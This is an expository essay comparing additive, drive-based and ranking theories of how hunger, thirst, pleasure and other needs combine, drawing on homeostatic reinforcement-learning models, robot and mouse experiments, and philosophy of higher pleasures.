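An outcome that moves the body further from its set points has a negative reward. The table shows the rewards of some meals when n = 4 and m = 2.

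| Hunger gap | Thirst gap | Drive before eating | Drive after eating | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 8 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 → 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 → 8 | 10 | 141.4 | 118.7 | 22.7 |

All three meals reduce the hunger gap by two units. The meal is worth three times as much to the very hungry animal in the first row as to the slightly hungry one in the second. The animal in the third row is as hungry as the first but also thirsty, and the meal is worth about a third less to it than to the first.

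To get both effects, Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. When an animal has only one need, the drive is the gap raised to the power n/m. If n is larger than m, the drive climbs more steeply as the gap grows, so a hungrier animal gains more from the same meal. If n and m were both 2, the drive would be the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and removing two units of hunger would be worth 2 at any level of hunger, provided the animal lacked nothing else. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) correctly identifies n = m = 2 as the Euclidean case, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) had placed at n = m = 1.

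Because m must exceed 1, relieving one need is worth less when another need is large. If m were 1, the drive would be a plain sum of fourth powers, and the meal in the first row would be worth 10,000 − 4,096 = 5,904 whether or not the animal was thirsty. But a square root grows more slowly as the number under it gets larger, so when thirst has made that number large, the same drop in hunger lowers the root less.

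The drive also increases when the body has more of something than its set point. For an animal with a hunger gap of 4 and no other need, a portion of 4 is worth 16, a portion of 6 is worth 12, a portion of 8 is worth nothing and a portion of 10 is worth −20. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing for this rise and fall, because models that multiply reward size by deprivation level predict that bigger portions are always better. Even below the set point, each extra unit of food is worth less than the last, so the agent prefers the less risky of two options with the same average.

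In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their drives, but his theory had trouble explaining actions taken before a need arises. In one experiment, rats received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same, because warming up early keeps its later deviations small. They prove that an agent that discounts the future and maximises its total reward also minimises its discounted total deviation from the set points.

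### How thirst changes the value of food

In this model, the values of eating and drinking cannot simply be added, because relieving either need makes it more valuable to relieve the other. An animal whose hunger and thirst gaps are both 10 gains 22.7 by reducing either one alone to 8. Reducing both to 8 lowers its drive from 141.4 to 90.5, a reward of 50.9, which is more than 22.7 + 22.7 = 45.4.

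For very small changes, the model behaves like a weighted sum. With these exponents, the weight on hunger is 2x³/D, where x is the hunger gap. At a gap of 10, the weight is 20 per unit if the animal lacks nothing else and about 14 if its thirst gap is also 10. The theory therefore provides the weights that a sum needs, but they change each time the animal eats or drinks.

An additive scale can fit such an animal's choices when the outcomes are certain. Taking a square root never changes which of two numbers is larger, so an animal that picks the outcome with the lowest drive also picks the one with the lowest sum of fourth powers. The quantities in this sum are not the rewards, but the choices still fit it, and thirst does not alter the animal's preference between, say, more food and more warmth. Bergstrom's example with logarithms worked the same way.

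Gambles are different because choosing between them depends on the size of the rewards as well as their ranking. Suppose an animal can either have a meal that leaves its hunger gap at 8, or take an even chance of ending at 10 or at 5. If it isn't thirsty, the gamble leaves it with an average drive of (100 + 25) / 2 = 62.5, which is lower than the 64 left by the meal, so it should gamble. If its thirst is at 10, the gamble leaves an average drive of 122.3 and the meal leaves 118.7, so it should take the meal. Thirst has reversed its preference between two options that differ only in food, which could never happen if the animal maximised the expected value of a sum over domains.

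### Do needs compete in animals?

Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs inhibit one another. Animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. But hungry animals may mate less because looking for food leaves them less time, even if mating would be as rewarding as ever. A better test would measure the value of one reward while changing an unrelated need.

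In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port for food when they heard one tone and to another port for water when they heard a second. After a night without food, the mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials. After a night without water, the pattern reversed. Most of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to both tones, which suggests a shared signal of motivational value. They responded more strongly to the tone for whatever the mouse lacked.

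The researchers then stimulated hunger-promoting neurons in mice that had free access to food and water. The average dopamine response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.05 standard deviations. The response to the water tone went from 1.93 to 1.45, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With n = 4 and m = 2, closing a thirst gap of 2 reduces drive by 4 in an animal that isn't hungry, but by only 0.08 in one with a hunger gap of 10. If dopamine tracked this reduction, the response to the water tone should have almost vanished.

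This result is evidence against strong competition between needs, but doesn't rule it out. Mice with free access to water have little thirst to relieve, so their responses to the water tone may have reflected something other than need. The model's main prediction is also about thirsty mice that are hungry too, but the researchers tested mice that were short of either food or water, not both.

*Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) applied a two-need version of the model to mice choosing between water and salt water. Both real and simulated animals drank little when they lacked nothing and a lot when they were short of water and sodium. A model without competition, in which m = 1, could produce the same broad pattern.

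Older evidence counts against the idea that a fall in drive is rewarding at all. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes studies in which rats could press a bar to send nutrients straight to their stomachs. In some, the rats did not press at all, and in others they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates what food will do for the body from its taste and smell, without waiting for digestion, so food that bypasses the mouth brings no reward. They point to an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount to their stomachs.

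This reply is a better explanation for the rats that did not press than for those that pressed a little. It also does not resolve a problem with how the model explains fullness. In the model, animals stop eating when their bodies reach the set point, however the food got there, but dogs given their daily calories through a vein did not eat less.

Even if the drive model predicted choices perfectly, it might not describe how food feels. In *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* (1991), rats began to eat when experimenters cooled the hypothalamus, a brain region, but the rats' facial reactions to tastes did not change. A change inside the body can apparently make an animal want food more without making it like food more. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is the signal an agent learns from, so it is closer to motivational value than to the pleasure Cabanac's subjects reported.

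### Kerdotism

Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, extends need-dependence from the body to everything a living agent might care about. He calls his theory Kerdotism. A gain is a perceived improvement in the agent's state and a loss is a perceived worsening. Gains and losses fall into five dimensions:

1. the agent's own body and feelings
2. tools and material resources
3. standing in the eyes of others
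4. benefits shared with a group
5. benefits to other people alone

One act can bring gains in several dimensions, as when someone who shares food with neighbours also earns a good reputation.

Before acting, an agent estimates the size of each gain and loss and discounts it by epistemic distance, meaning how unlikely the outcome seems and how remote it seems in time or space. Vivid imagination shortens this distance, and Kypreos uses this to explain why gamblers who know the odds still bet. The agent also weights each dimension in proportion to how far its current state is from neutral on that dimension, so the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The weight on the body rises most steeply, because an agent whose body fails can do nothing else. The agent then compares total gains and losses on a single scale and acts if the net gain is large enough to allow for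 uncertainty.

Kerdotism is closer to a weighted sum than Keramati and Gutkin's drive model is. In Kerdotism, a shortage raises the weight on its own dimension. Poverty makes money count for more, but reputation matters less only by comparison. In the drive model, hunger directly lowers the value of a drink. Keramati and Gutkin note that models that multiply a reward by the level of deprivation capture neither this inhibition nor risk aversion. Kerdotism seems to share that limitation.

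Kypreos argues that agents must have a common scale because they could not otherwise make trade-offs between different kinds of gain. But people can choose between options without comparing amounts. A walker who always put safety before food could easily decide what to do on a dangerous path without measuring the two on a common scale.

Kypreos says his theory is a conceptual architecture that nobody could yet implement directly. He sets out the order of the steps but leaves open how an agent estimates the size of a gain, and he says that expected gain needs further formal and empirical work. To apply kerdotism to the walker in the hills, we would need numbers that it doesn't supply: a value for supper, a discount for the hour's walk, a neutral level of hunger and a weight for the sore foot.

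The theory makes some qualitative predictions, such as that agents revise their evaluations more after an unexpected loss than after an unexpected gain. Its claim that agents always choose what they expect to bring the greatest net gain is harder to test. Because the theory counts helping others as a gain, it fits self-sacrifice as easily as selfishness, much as Bentham's theory fits the fasting monk.

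### A robot with two needs

Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, used a small humanoid robot to study whether pleasure helps an agent meet its needs, and whether it has to be tied to those needs to do so. The robot had an energy deficit and a hydration deficit, which both grew steadily, and it died if either reached 100. Red balls served as food and green balls as drink, and in the first two experiments each bite reduced the relevant deficit by 10. The robot generally pursued the need with the stronger motivation:

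motivation = deficit + deficit × α × cue

The cue is the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, or zero if there is none, and α sets how strongly the sight of a ball attracts the robot. Suppose its hunger is 50 with no food in view, and its thirst is 40 with a drink of size 1 in view. If α is 0.1, thirst scores 44 and hunger scores 50, so the robot keeps looking for food. If α is 0.6, thirst scores 64 and the robot goes for the drink.

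Lewis and Cañamero used α to represent the effect of pleasure. In some runs they fixed it at a low, medium or high value, so pleasure did not depend on need. In others, a simulated hormone raised α whenever a deficit began to shrink, for example when the robot started to eat, and the effect then faded within seconds.

Lewis and Cañamero measured the robot's comfort by multiplying the margins its two deficits left before death and taking the square root. Discomfort is 100 minus this figure. They preferred this to averaging the deficits because an average can rate a dead robot as better off than a living one. A robot with deficits of 100 and 0 is dead, but its average of 50 is lower than the 60 of a living robot with both deficits at 60. Their formula gives the dead robot a comfort of √(0 × 100) = 0 and the living one √(40 × 40) = 40.

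They ran each setting ten times, for up to six minutes a run, in two arenas. In the easy arena, food and drink were plentiful and visible. In the hard arena, the food and drink were in separate areas and a box blocked the view.

| Pleasure | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena | Deaths, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed, medium | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
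| Fixed, high | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Tied to need | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where more pleasure meant less discomfort. In the hard arena, the high setting gave the lowest average discomfort but more deaths than the medium one (four versus two). A robot that found every ball very attractive kept consuming whatever was in front of it while its other deficit approached the limit. With only ten runs per setting, the difference between medium and high could easily be chance, but the nine deaths at the low setting are much harder to explain that way.

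Tying pleasure to need did not give the best survival, but Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned the hormone's settings. The hormone's advantage was flexibility, because it made the robot persist while eating or drinking without distracting it as much at other times. A fixed α that made the robot stay longer at a ball also made it more easily distracted by other balls.

In a third experiment, drink was scarce, and some robots received an extra burst of hormone for eating or for drinking, regardless of nutrition. Four of the ten robots without the extra pleasure died, compared with one of those that got it from drinking and three of those that got it from eating. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Average discomfort was 57.6 without the extra pleasure, 50.1 when it came from drinking, and 52.2 when it came from eating. Lewis and Cañamero had not expected extra pleasure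 from the plentiful food to help. They explain that these robots ate for longer, became thirstier in the meantime, and then drank more when they reached a drink.

The experiments suggest that pleasure can help an agent meet its needs without measuring them. They provide no evidence about how pleasure feels, because the robot's pleasure is only a number that changes what the robot pursues.

### Curiosity, art and friendship

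The drive model has trouble explaining why someone who is well fed, warm and rested can still enjoy a concert. When every variable is at its set point, the drive is zero and can't fall any further, so nothing that happens next can be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they call extending it to social rewards and novelty a "key challenge".

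One option is to look for more set points, and social contact is the most promising candidate. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* (2023) describes a model that Matthews and Tye proposed in 2019, in which the brain detects how much social contact an animal has, compares it with a set point and acts to close the gap. *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* reports evidence for such a system in mice, which interacted more than usual after a period alone, much as a hungry animal eats more. One group of neurons was active during isolation, and another was active when the mice were back in company. The mice needed touch to satisfy their social need.

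The comparison with hunger works less well for long isolation. According to *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* (2022), short and long isolation have opposite effects on social behaviour, but if the set point were fixed, longer isolation should only strengthen the drive for social contact. In Matthews and Tye's model, extreme or chronic isolation can shift the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that changes with experience could also explain drug tolerance. But unless researchers can measure the shift independently, they can use it to fit almost any result.

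Even a complete account of social need would leave out much of friendship. One loaf can satisfy hunger as well as another, but talking to a stranger for the same length of time does not console someone who misses a dead friend.

Another reply is that people learn to value things that predict that a need will be met. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of money this way, and music might likewise become appealing because people hear it in company. However, such learned value should fade when the prediction stops coming true. Thirsty animals gradually stopped pecking a key once it no longer delivered water, whereas people who listen to music alone for years do not generally lose interest in it.

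Yoshida and colleagues suggest a second kind of reward to account for curiosity. Some AI researchers already build agents that receive an internal reward for reaching unexplored states or for finding that their predictions were wrong. Such a reward could help an agent with bodily needs, since one that has found water still has to look for food. This explains why curiosity is useful, but the added reward is not a fall in drive. An agent that weighs the two kinds of reward against each other needs an exchange rate between them, which is the same problem the weighted sum had.

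Keramati and Gutkin face the same issue with very tasty food, which people eat when they are no longer hungry. They add a constant T to its reward:

r = D(before) − D(after) + T

For a single need whose drive is the square of the gap, they show that adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in a portion. If T is 8 and K is 2, the agent behaves as if its set point were two units higher, so it overeats.

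A defender of set points could use this result to explain any pleasure that goes beyond need by saying that the person's set point must be higher than we thought. A physiologist can check such a claim about temperature by finding when the body starts to shiver or sweat. Nobody has an equivalent test for music, so saying that a concert-goer has a set point for music adds nothing to the observation that she enjoys it.

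## The ranking view: needs are put in order, not added

Someone who has not slept for two days cannot make up for it by eating well. The additive view sums feelings, and the drive model reduces the state of the body to a single figure, so in both, relieving one need can offset neglecting another. On the ranking view, needs differ in kind, and an agent with several needs has to decide which comes first.

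The neuropsychologist Mark Solms defends a version of this view. He thinks of the body as a collection of homeostats, each keeping one variable near its set point. In the discussions published as *Mark Solms, Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass et al., 2022), he imagines having a thirst of 6 out of 10 and a sleepiness of 4 out of 10. If he tracked only his total need, it would be 10 out of 20, and he might conclude that sleep was enough. "You can't just summate all of these and bring down the total number," he says, because anyone who did would die.

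The example does not refute adding. Sleep would lower the total from 10 to 6 and water would lower it to 4, so an animal trying to bring the total to zero would drink first and then sleep. The argument is stronger if one need grows while the other shrinks. If thirst rises to 9 while sleepiness falls to 0, the total drops from 10 to 9. By a plain sum, the animal is better off, even though it is dying of thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's drive avoids this mistake because it rises steeply as deficits get large. With the exponents used earlier, it goes from 39 to 81 in this case. Solms's argument therefore works against adding raw deficits, but not against every way of combining them.

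He also argues that a total leaves out information the animal needs. An animal that has only a score of 10 can't tell whether to look for water or for somewhere to lie down. Solms thinks thirst feels different from sleepiness because the quality of a feeling identifies the need. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, adds that this lets an organism concentrate on the matter at hand without assessing its whole state. This is a good objection to having only the total, but a walker who adds up her hunger, her tiredness and the pain in her foot can still tell them apart.

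### How one need comes to be felt

In Solms's account, the body handles most of its needs automatically. A cook in a hot kitchen sweats without deciding to. When sweating no longer cools him enough, he has to do something else, such as leave the kitchen. He cannot act on all his needs at once, so one takes priority, and that is the one he feels. People likewise regulate their blood gases without noticing, but in a room full of carbon dioxide they feel alarm at suffocating, and the need for air takes priority.

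Solms places this selection in the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue in the midbrain. All the homeostats send it whatever error they have failed to correct. Following the neuroscientist Björn Merker, he thinks it works with two neighbouring regions to select what the animal does next. Patients with damage to the periaqueductal grey can be awake but unresponsive. This is good evidence that people need the region to respond to anything, but weaker evidence that it ranks needs, since damage to a structure that added them up could have the same effect.

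The order of priorities changes with the situation, so the same event can put safety first at one time and not at another. Timmer, an engineer, quotes an example from Solms's book *The Hidden Spring*. Solms went jogging before dawn and startled a flock of sheep, which almost fell over one another to get away. When he passed them again an hour later, in daylight, they barely looked at him.

Solms writes that "all needs cannot be felt at once." The walker in the hills might disagree, because she would say she was hungry, tired and sore. Solms could reply that her attention moves quickly from one feeling to another. If he is right, the additive view has one less problem, because there are never two simultaneous feelings to combine. Her experience would be a single stream, like the one Kahneman and colleagues' theorem assumes. But to total the stream, a theorist would still have to say how a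 minute of hunger compares with a minute of pain.

### Priority as a changing weight

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, give the theory a mathematical form. It draws on active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which organisms act to make their sensations match their predictions. Some of these predictions concern the body, such as that its temperature will stay near 37°C. Let e be the error in one prediction and ω its precision, which is the confidence the organism places in that error. The organism minimises a quantity called free energy:

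F = ½(ω·e² − log ω)

The higher the precision, the more strongly an error drives action. A need can therefore become more pressing when the context raises ω, even if the body's deficit stays the same.

*Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation* (Timmer, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies these ideas to a simulated water animal called Hydar. Hydar prefers the temperature at the surface but the food at a depth of two metres, so it cannot fully satisfy both preferences. Each need has its own errors and precisions, and both needs influence whether the animal moves up or down.

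A stripped-down version, with one error for each need and fixed precisions, shows how the conflict works out. At depth x, the temperature error is x and the food error is 2 − x. The animal then minimises

ω_temp · x² + ω_food · (2 − x)²

and settles at x = 2·ω_food / (ω_temp + ω_food). If the precisions are equal, it stops at one metre, where neither need is fully met. If the precision for food is nine times as high, it stops at 1.8 metres. This is a weighted sum of squared errors with weights that can change. The animal comes close to putting food first only when one weight is much larger than the other, so the formal theory is less opposed to adding than Solms's remarks about thirst and sleepiness suggest.

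Solms and Friston also give a rule for changing the weights:

rate of change of ω = ½(1/ω − e²)

If an error is larger than the animal expected, the error's precision falls. If an error e persists, its precision ω settles at 1/e², so an error of 2 has a precision of 1/4 and an error of 4 has a precision of 1/16. The pull on action is ω times e, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as the error doubles from 2 to 4. On its own, this rule would make a starving animal less and less interested in food.

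Something else must therefore keep vital needs at the top of the ranking. Timmer explains that, in Solms's theory, the brain first sets precisions by recognising the kind of situation it is in and drawing on experience, and then adjusts them as events unfold. In the simulation, the designer chose the starting precisions. When Timmer added noise first to one external sensor and then to the other, Hydar's precision estimates closely tracked the noise, but estimating how reliable a sensor is differs from estimating how urgent a need is.

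### Drives that vote

*The Mind in the Wheel* (Slime Mold Time Mold, 2025), a series by pseudonymous science bloggers, models the mind as a parliament of drives. In this model, each drive is a control system that tries to bring its own error to zero. It votes for actions that it predicts will reduce its error and against those that will increase it. A drive with a larger error has more votes, though the bloggers suggest that the number may instead depend on the predicted change in error. That would explain why someone who is not in pain still avoids touching a hot stove.

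The bloggers think it more likely that each drive in such a parliament supports many actions at once, and that the action with the most votes overall wins. The simplest rule would be to let the strongest single bid win. In their example, a hamburger gets support from separate hungers for salt, fat and calories. Suppose these cast 20, 25 and 30 votes for the hamburger, while loneliness casts 60 for visiting a friend. The hamburger wins by 75 to 60 if votes are pooled, but the person visits the friend if the strongest single bid wins.

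The needs are separate in this model, but their votes add up. The votes represent motivational value, and Slime Mold Time Mold say that nothing in the mind votes for happiness, which they regard as a by-product of correcting errors. In a later instalment, they argue that the mind does not represent "value" at all, because each drive keeps its own record of which actions help it. If so, an experimenter would find no stored total, even though pooled votes determined every choice.

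The bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold add two conditions to the basic rule. Very weak votes are ignored, so a slightly hungry person stays at home. The winner also needs a clear margin, so if drinking coffee gets 151 votes and running for the bus gets 152, the person does neither. They call all this speculation, and say that the voting rules, and what it means for one drive to be stronger than another, are still to be discovered. Until someone specifies these, the model can be made to fit most choices after the fact.

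Byrnes objects in *Re SMTM* that drives do not vote directly on voluntary actions but contribute to a shared reward signal, from which the brain learns what to do. He also sees no need for a threshold, because staying at home is itself a plan that saves energy, and slight hunger is too weak a reason to outweigh it. He gives the example of sometimes drinking less now so that he won't need a toilet later, although his bladder is currently sending no error. The voting model can explain this because its drives anticipate errors. It is harder for the model to explain his observation that people learn many things unconnected with any one drive, such as how to spell.

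### Mice that were both hungry and thirsty

In an old puzzle, a donkey stands midway between food and water, equally hungry and thirsty, and dies because it has no reason to choose either. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice a version of this choice. They kept the mice short of both food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts within equally easy reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When the mice smelled a particular odour, they could get a little from whichever spout they licked first. Each mouse made hundreds of choices before it was sated.

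The researchers compared the results with what three ways of choosing would produce. A mouse that ranked its needs would satisfy one completely before turning to the other. A mouse that always attended to the larger need would do so until the two were equal, then alternate regularly. A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern.

Instead, the mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched, usually well before they were full. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The run lengths fitted a model in which each run had about a 6% chance of ending at each choice, which implies an average run of around 16 choices. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

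These results count against a fixed ranking, in which an animal meets its second need only after satisfying the first. They also count against the idea that an animal always serves its most urgent need, because mice kept drinking after their hunger had become greater than their thirst. The researchers measured each need by how much food or water a mouse went on to consume before it stopped, so the comparison is not fully independent of behaviour. But an error in that measure would not by itself produce long runs of the same choice.

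Simple addition does not explain the behavior much better. If each drop of water is worth less than the one before, a mouse that recalculates the best total at every choice should take some water, then some food, and soon start alternating. The researchers did not directly test an additive model, and one could produce long runs if it included a penalty for switching. It would also need some randomness, because the runs ended unpredictably.

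Richman and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the state of the brain moves like a ball jostled on a surface with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Greater thirst deepens the water hollow, so the ball is more likely to stay there, but random jolts can still knock it out. The model correctly predicted that mice would switch more often after a longer wait between choices. When the researchers artificially stimulated thirst in hungry mice, the mice only sometimes switched to water, which also fits the model. About a fifth of the neurons they recorded carried information about the coming choice in the second before the odour. So the mice had usually settled on food or water before the options appeared, and their needs affected how long they stayed settled.

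### Comparing needs without adding them

An agent that serves only its most urgent need, like the animal that chose the river over the sheltered spring, has to know which need is greatest but not by how much. An agent that adds needs together must also know their relative sizes. If one option relieves a single need by 6 and another relieves two needs by 4 each, the second gives more total relief, 8 compared with 6. But if the true sizes are the squares of these numbers, the first gives more, 36 compared with 32. Squaring every number can reverse a comparison of sums, but it never changes which single need is largest.

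The philosopher Chandra Sripada replies to defenders of ranking that it relies on a hidden common currency. Even an agent that only ranks its needs must measure them in a common unit, because doubling the numbers for thirst alone could put thirst ahead of hunger. An agent could avoid comparing levels by following a fixed list, such as "breathe if short of air, otherwise drink if short of water", but the list could not adapt to circumstances as Solms's sheep did.

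Ignoring all but the most urgent need can be wasteful. Suppose the walker's hunger is 10 and her thirst is 9. A pie would reduce her hunger by 6, and a bowl of soup would reduce both her hunger and her thirst by 5. Under a winner-take-all rule, she picks the pie because it relieves her hunger most. She gives up 5 units of relief from thirst for 1 extra unit of relief from hunger.

She can avoid this waste without adding her needs together. The pie would leave her with a hunger of 4 and a thirst of 9, and the soup with a hunger of 5 and a thirst of 4. If she chooses the option whose worst remaining need is smallest, she compares 9 with 5 and takes the soup. The waste came from choosing a need before looking at what each option would do for the others.

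The new rule also has a problem. Suppose one option leaves one of ten needs at 5 and the rest at zero, while another leaves all ten at 4.9. The rule selects the second option because 4.9 is less than 5, even though nine needs are much worse off. An agent that looks only at order cannot account for the tiny gain and the large losses, so ranking is not enough if the sizes of these differences matter.

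### Higher and lower pleasures

Some philosophers rank pleasures by their value instead of ranking needs by their urgency. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (Crisp and Kringelbach, 2017) traces the idea to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates calculates that a philosopher king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's. A ratio like this is compatible with adding pleasures, since 730 days of the tyrant's life would contain more pleasure than one day of the king's.

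John Stuart Mill seems to deny that a large enough amount of a lower pleasure can make up for the loss of a higher one. In *Utilitarianism*, he argues that pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are worth more than those of mere sensation. He counts one pleasure as higher in quality than another if people who know both would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of".

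The last few words of this test matter because a human life can hold only so much pleasure. The fifty years that the soldier gave up would have contained 292,000 waking hours. If an evening at the opera were worth 300,000 hours of drinking lemonade, fifty years of lemonade would not be enough to replace it. The two pleasures could still be added, because the opera would be worth a fixed amount of lemonade. Mill's judges would refuse the trade whether no amount of lemonade could match the opera or the amount needed was just more than a life could hold.

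Philosophers call the stronger claim lexical superiority, after the way a dictionary orders words. The second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Similarly, if opera is lexically superior to lemonade, more opera is always better than less, and lemonade matters only between options with equal amounts of opera. This ordering is separable, so it meets the central condition of Debreu's theorem, but it is not continuous. Even a thousandth of a second of opera outranks a whole summer of lemonade, but zero seconds does not. Because the ranking reverses abruptly when the amount of opera reaches zero, no additive scale can represent it.

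This jump is hard to defend. A long series of pleasures could run from the opera to the lemonade, each only slightly less refined than the one before. If a larger amount of the next pleasure could always make up for the small loss in quality, some huge amount of lemonade would be better than the opera. Someone who denies this must hold that, at some point in the series, no amount of one pleasure could be as good as a fixed amount of an almost identical one. They could avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, but then the pleasures would no longer form a ranking.

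Risk is also a problem for lexical rules, because almost every decision slightly changes a person's chance of hearing an opera one day. If any increase in that chance outweighs all the lemonade in the world, lemonade will hardly ever affect what that person should do. Similarly, if breathing had absolute priority over eating, nobody could justify crossing a road to buy bread, because a car might hit them. Lexical rules may still help prevent fatal choices, but they need a threshold below which risks do not count.

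Crisp and Kringelbach use neuroscience to argue, against Mill, that pleasure is a single feeling shared by very different experiences. A defender of Mill could say that there are two feelings, higher and lower pleasantness, which cannot be traded against each other. In that case, one would expect them to depend on very different brain states. But brain-imaging studies have found very similar patterns of activity for food, sex, drugs, music, art and the company of loved ones. Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that an experience becomes pleasant when a common pleasure circuit is active alongside whatever else the brain is doing. They add that evolution tends to reuse existing circuits, and that a common currency makes it easier to choose between unlike pleasures.

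This evidence makes two kinds of pleasantness less likely, but it doesn't settle whether pleasures can be added. Similar activity in a brain region does not show that the same cells are doing the same thing. Crisp and Kringelbach allow that thought might transform an experience when it combines with pleasure, and they leave that question largely to introspection and argument. Even a single kind of pleasantness might not gain value at a constant rate. If the first hour of lemonade is worth 1/2 and each later hour is worth half the one before, the total never reaches 1, and an opera worth 2 will be better than any amount of lemonade. This version of Mill's view has no special circuit for higher pleasures and no jump at zero, but it does require giving up the assumption that equal stretches of the same feeling have equal value.

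### Separate learning, shared choice

In *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) take a middle way between keeping needs apart and adding them up. They built simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables near their set points. Some agents learned from one reward that combined all their needs. Others had a separate learner for each need, which estimated how much each action would help that need in the long run. These agents added up the learners' estimates for each action and favoured the one with the highest total.

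This avoids the waste of a winner-take-all rule. In the walker's case, a hunger learner would rate the pie at 6 and the soup at 5, and a thirst learner would rate them at 0 and 5, so the soup wins with a total of 10 to the pie's 6. The agents with separate learners coped better when their surroundings changed and when they had more needs to balance. They also explored more without being programmed to. An agent looking for water because it is thirsty may pass places where its hunger learner can discover food.

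The simulations support keeping needs separate while an agent learns, but they give no reason to avoid adding the values for each need when the agent chooses an action. They also do not show that pleasures can be added, because these values are predictions of how well an action will serve a need, and the agents feel nothing.

Adding separate estimates can go wrong if each learner calculates its estimates as if it alone will control what happens next. Suppose an agent stands between two doors, one leading to food and the other to water, and whichever door it uses will lock behind it. The hunger learner rates the food door at 10 and the water door at 0. It rates waiting at 9, because it calculates that value as if the agent will go through the food door a moment later. The thirst learner does the same for the water door. Each door then totals 10 and waiting totals 18, so the agent waits, and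 a moment later it faces the same totals again. It will starve like the donkey unless each learner bases its estimates on what the whole agent will do. Waiting that leads only to more waiting is then worth nothing, and the agent goes through one of the doors.

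## Do feelings from different sources add up?

People and animals often put up with something unpleasant to get something pleasant. Defenders of the additive view take this as evidence that feelings from different needs add up, but it may support only a weaker claim. In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, Brown and Birch describe motivational trade-offs as flexible decisions that take conflicting motivations into account, such as how much of an unpleasant stimulus to withstand for a reward.

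An agent can make trade-offs without adding anything. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare of Crustaceans* (2025) describes experiments in which Appel and Elwood gave hermit crabs gradually stronger electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in every kind of shell, but they abandoned a less preferred shell at a lower voltage than a preferred one. A crab could do this by following a separate rule for each kind of shell. Even a crab that puts the shock and the shell on one scale may be comparing them without adding, like an animal that acts only on its strongest need.

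### Cabanac's conflict experiments

Cabanac and LeBlanc asked people in swimsuits to walk on a treadmill in a cold room. At each of 25 combinations of slope (level to 24%) and air temperature (5°C to 25°C), the walkers separately rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise felt. Cabanac added the two ratings to make a map of total pleasure. In later sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. One walker chose a slope of 23.5% when the room was at 10°C, and a temperature of 26°C when the treadmill was level. Both choices fell in a part of that walker's map where the total was positive.

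The experiment shows that people trade warmth against effort, and the total roughly predicts where they settle, but other rules predict the same choice. Suppose that in a cold room a level treadmill feels −4 for cold and 0 for effort, a moderate slope feels −1 for each, and a steep slope feels 0 for cold and −4 for effort. The moderate slope has the best total (−2, against −4 for the others) and the mildest worst feeling (−1, against −4), so a walker who only wanted to keep her worst feeling as mild as possible would choose it too. Walking uphill also warms the body, so the experiment is partly about two ways to meet one need.

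In another treadmill experiment, people rated the discomfort in their chest and in their legs at various speeds and slopes. They then climbed 300 metres with either the speed or the slope fixed, and chose the other. One walker's choices matched a line of equal total discomfort better than the line for chest or leg discomfort alone. This is closer to a test of addition, because it compares the total with its parts. But the same walker took about 40 minutes for every climb, which means walking at about 4.5 km/h on a 10% slope and half that speed on a 20% slope. Someone who kept to a comfortable rate of work would do the same. Both discomforts also come from exertion, so adding them would be closer to intra-domain than to inter-domain summation.

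The taste experiment has a similar limit. Cabanac and Ferber mixed five levels of sweetness with five of sourness, and people rated the pleasure of each taste in separate sessions. When they could adjust one taste themselves, one person's choices fell in the areas of greatest pleasure in eight cases out of ten. However, a choice counted as a success if it matched the best area for sweetness, the best area for sourness or anything in between. The result shows that people can find a pleasant balance within one drink, but not how they would combine the pleasure of the drink with a feeling from another source, such as a sore foot.

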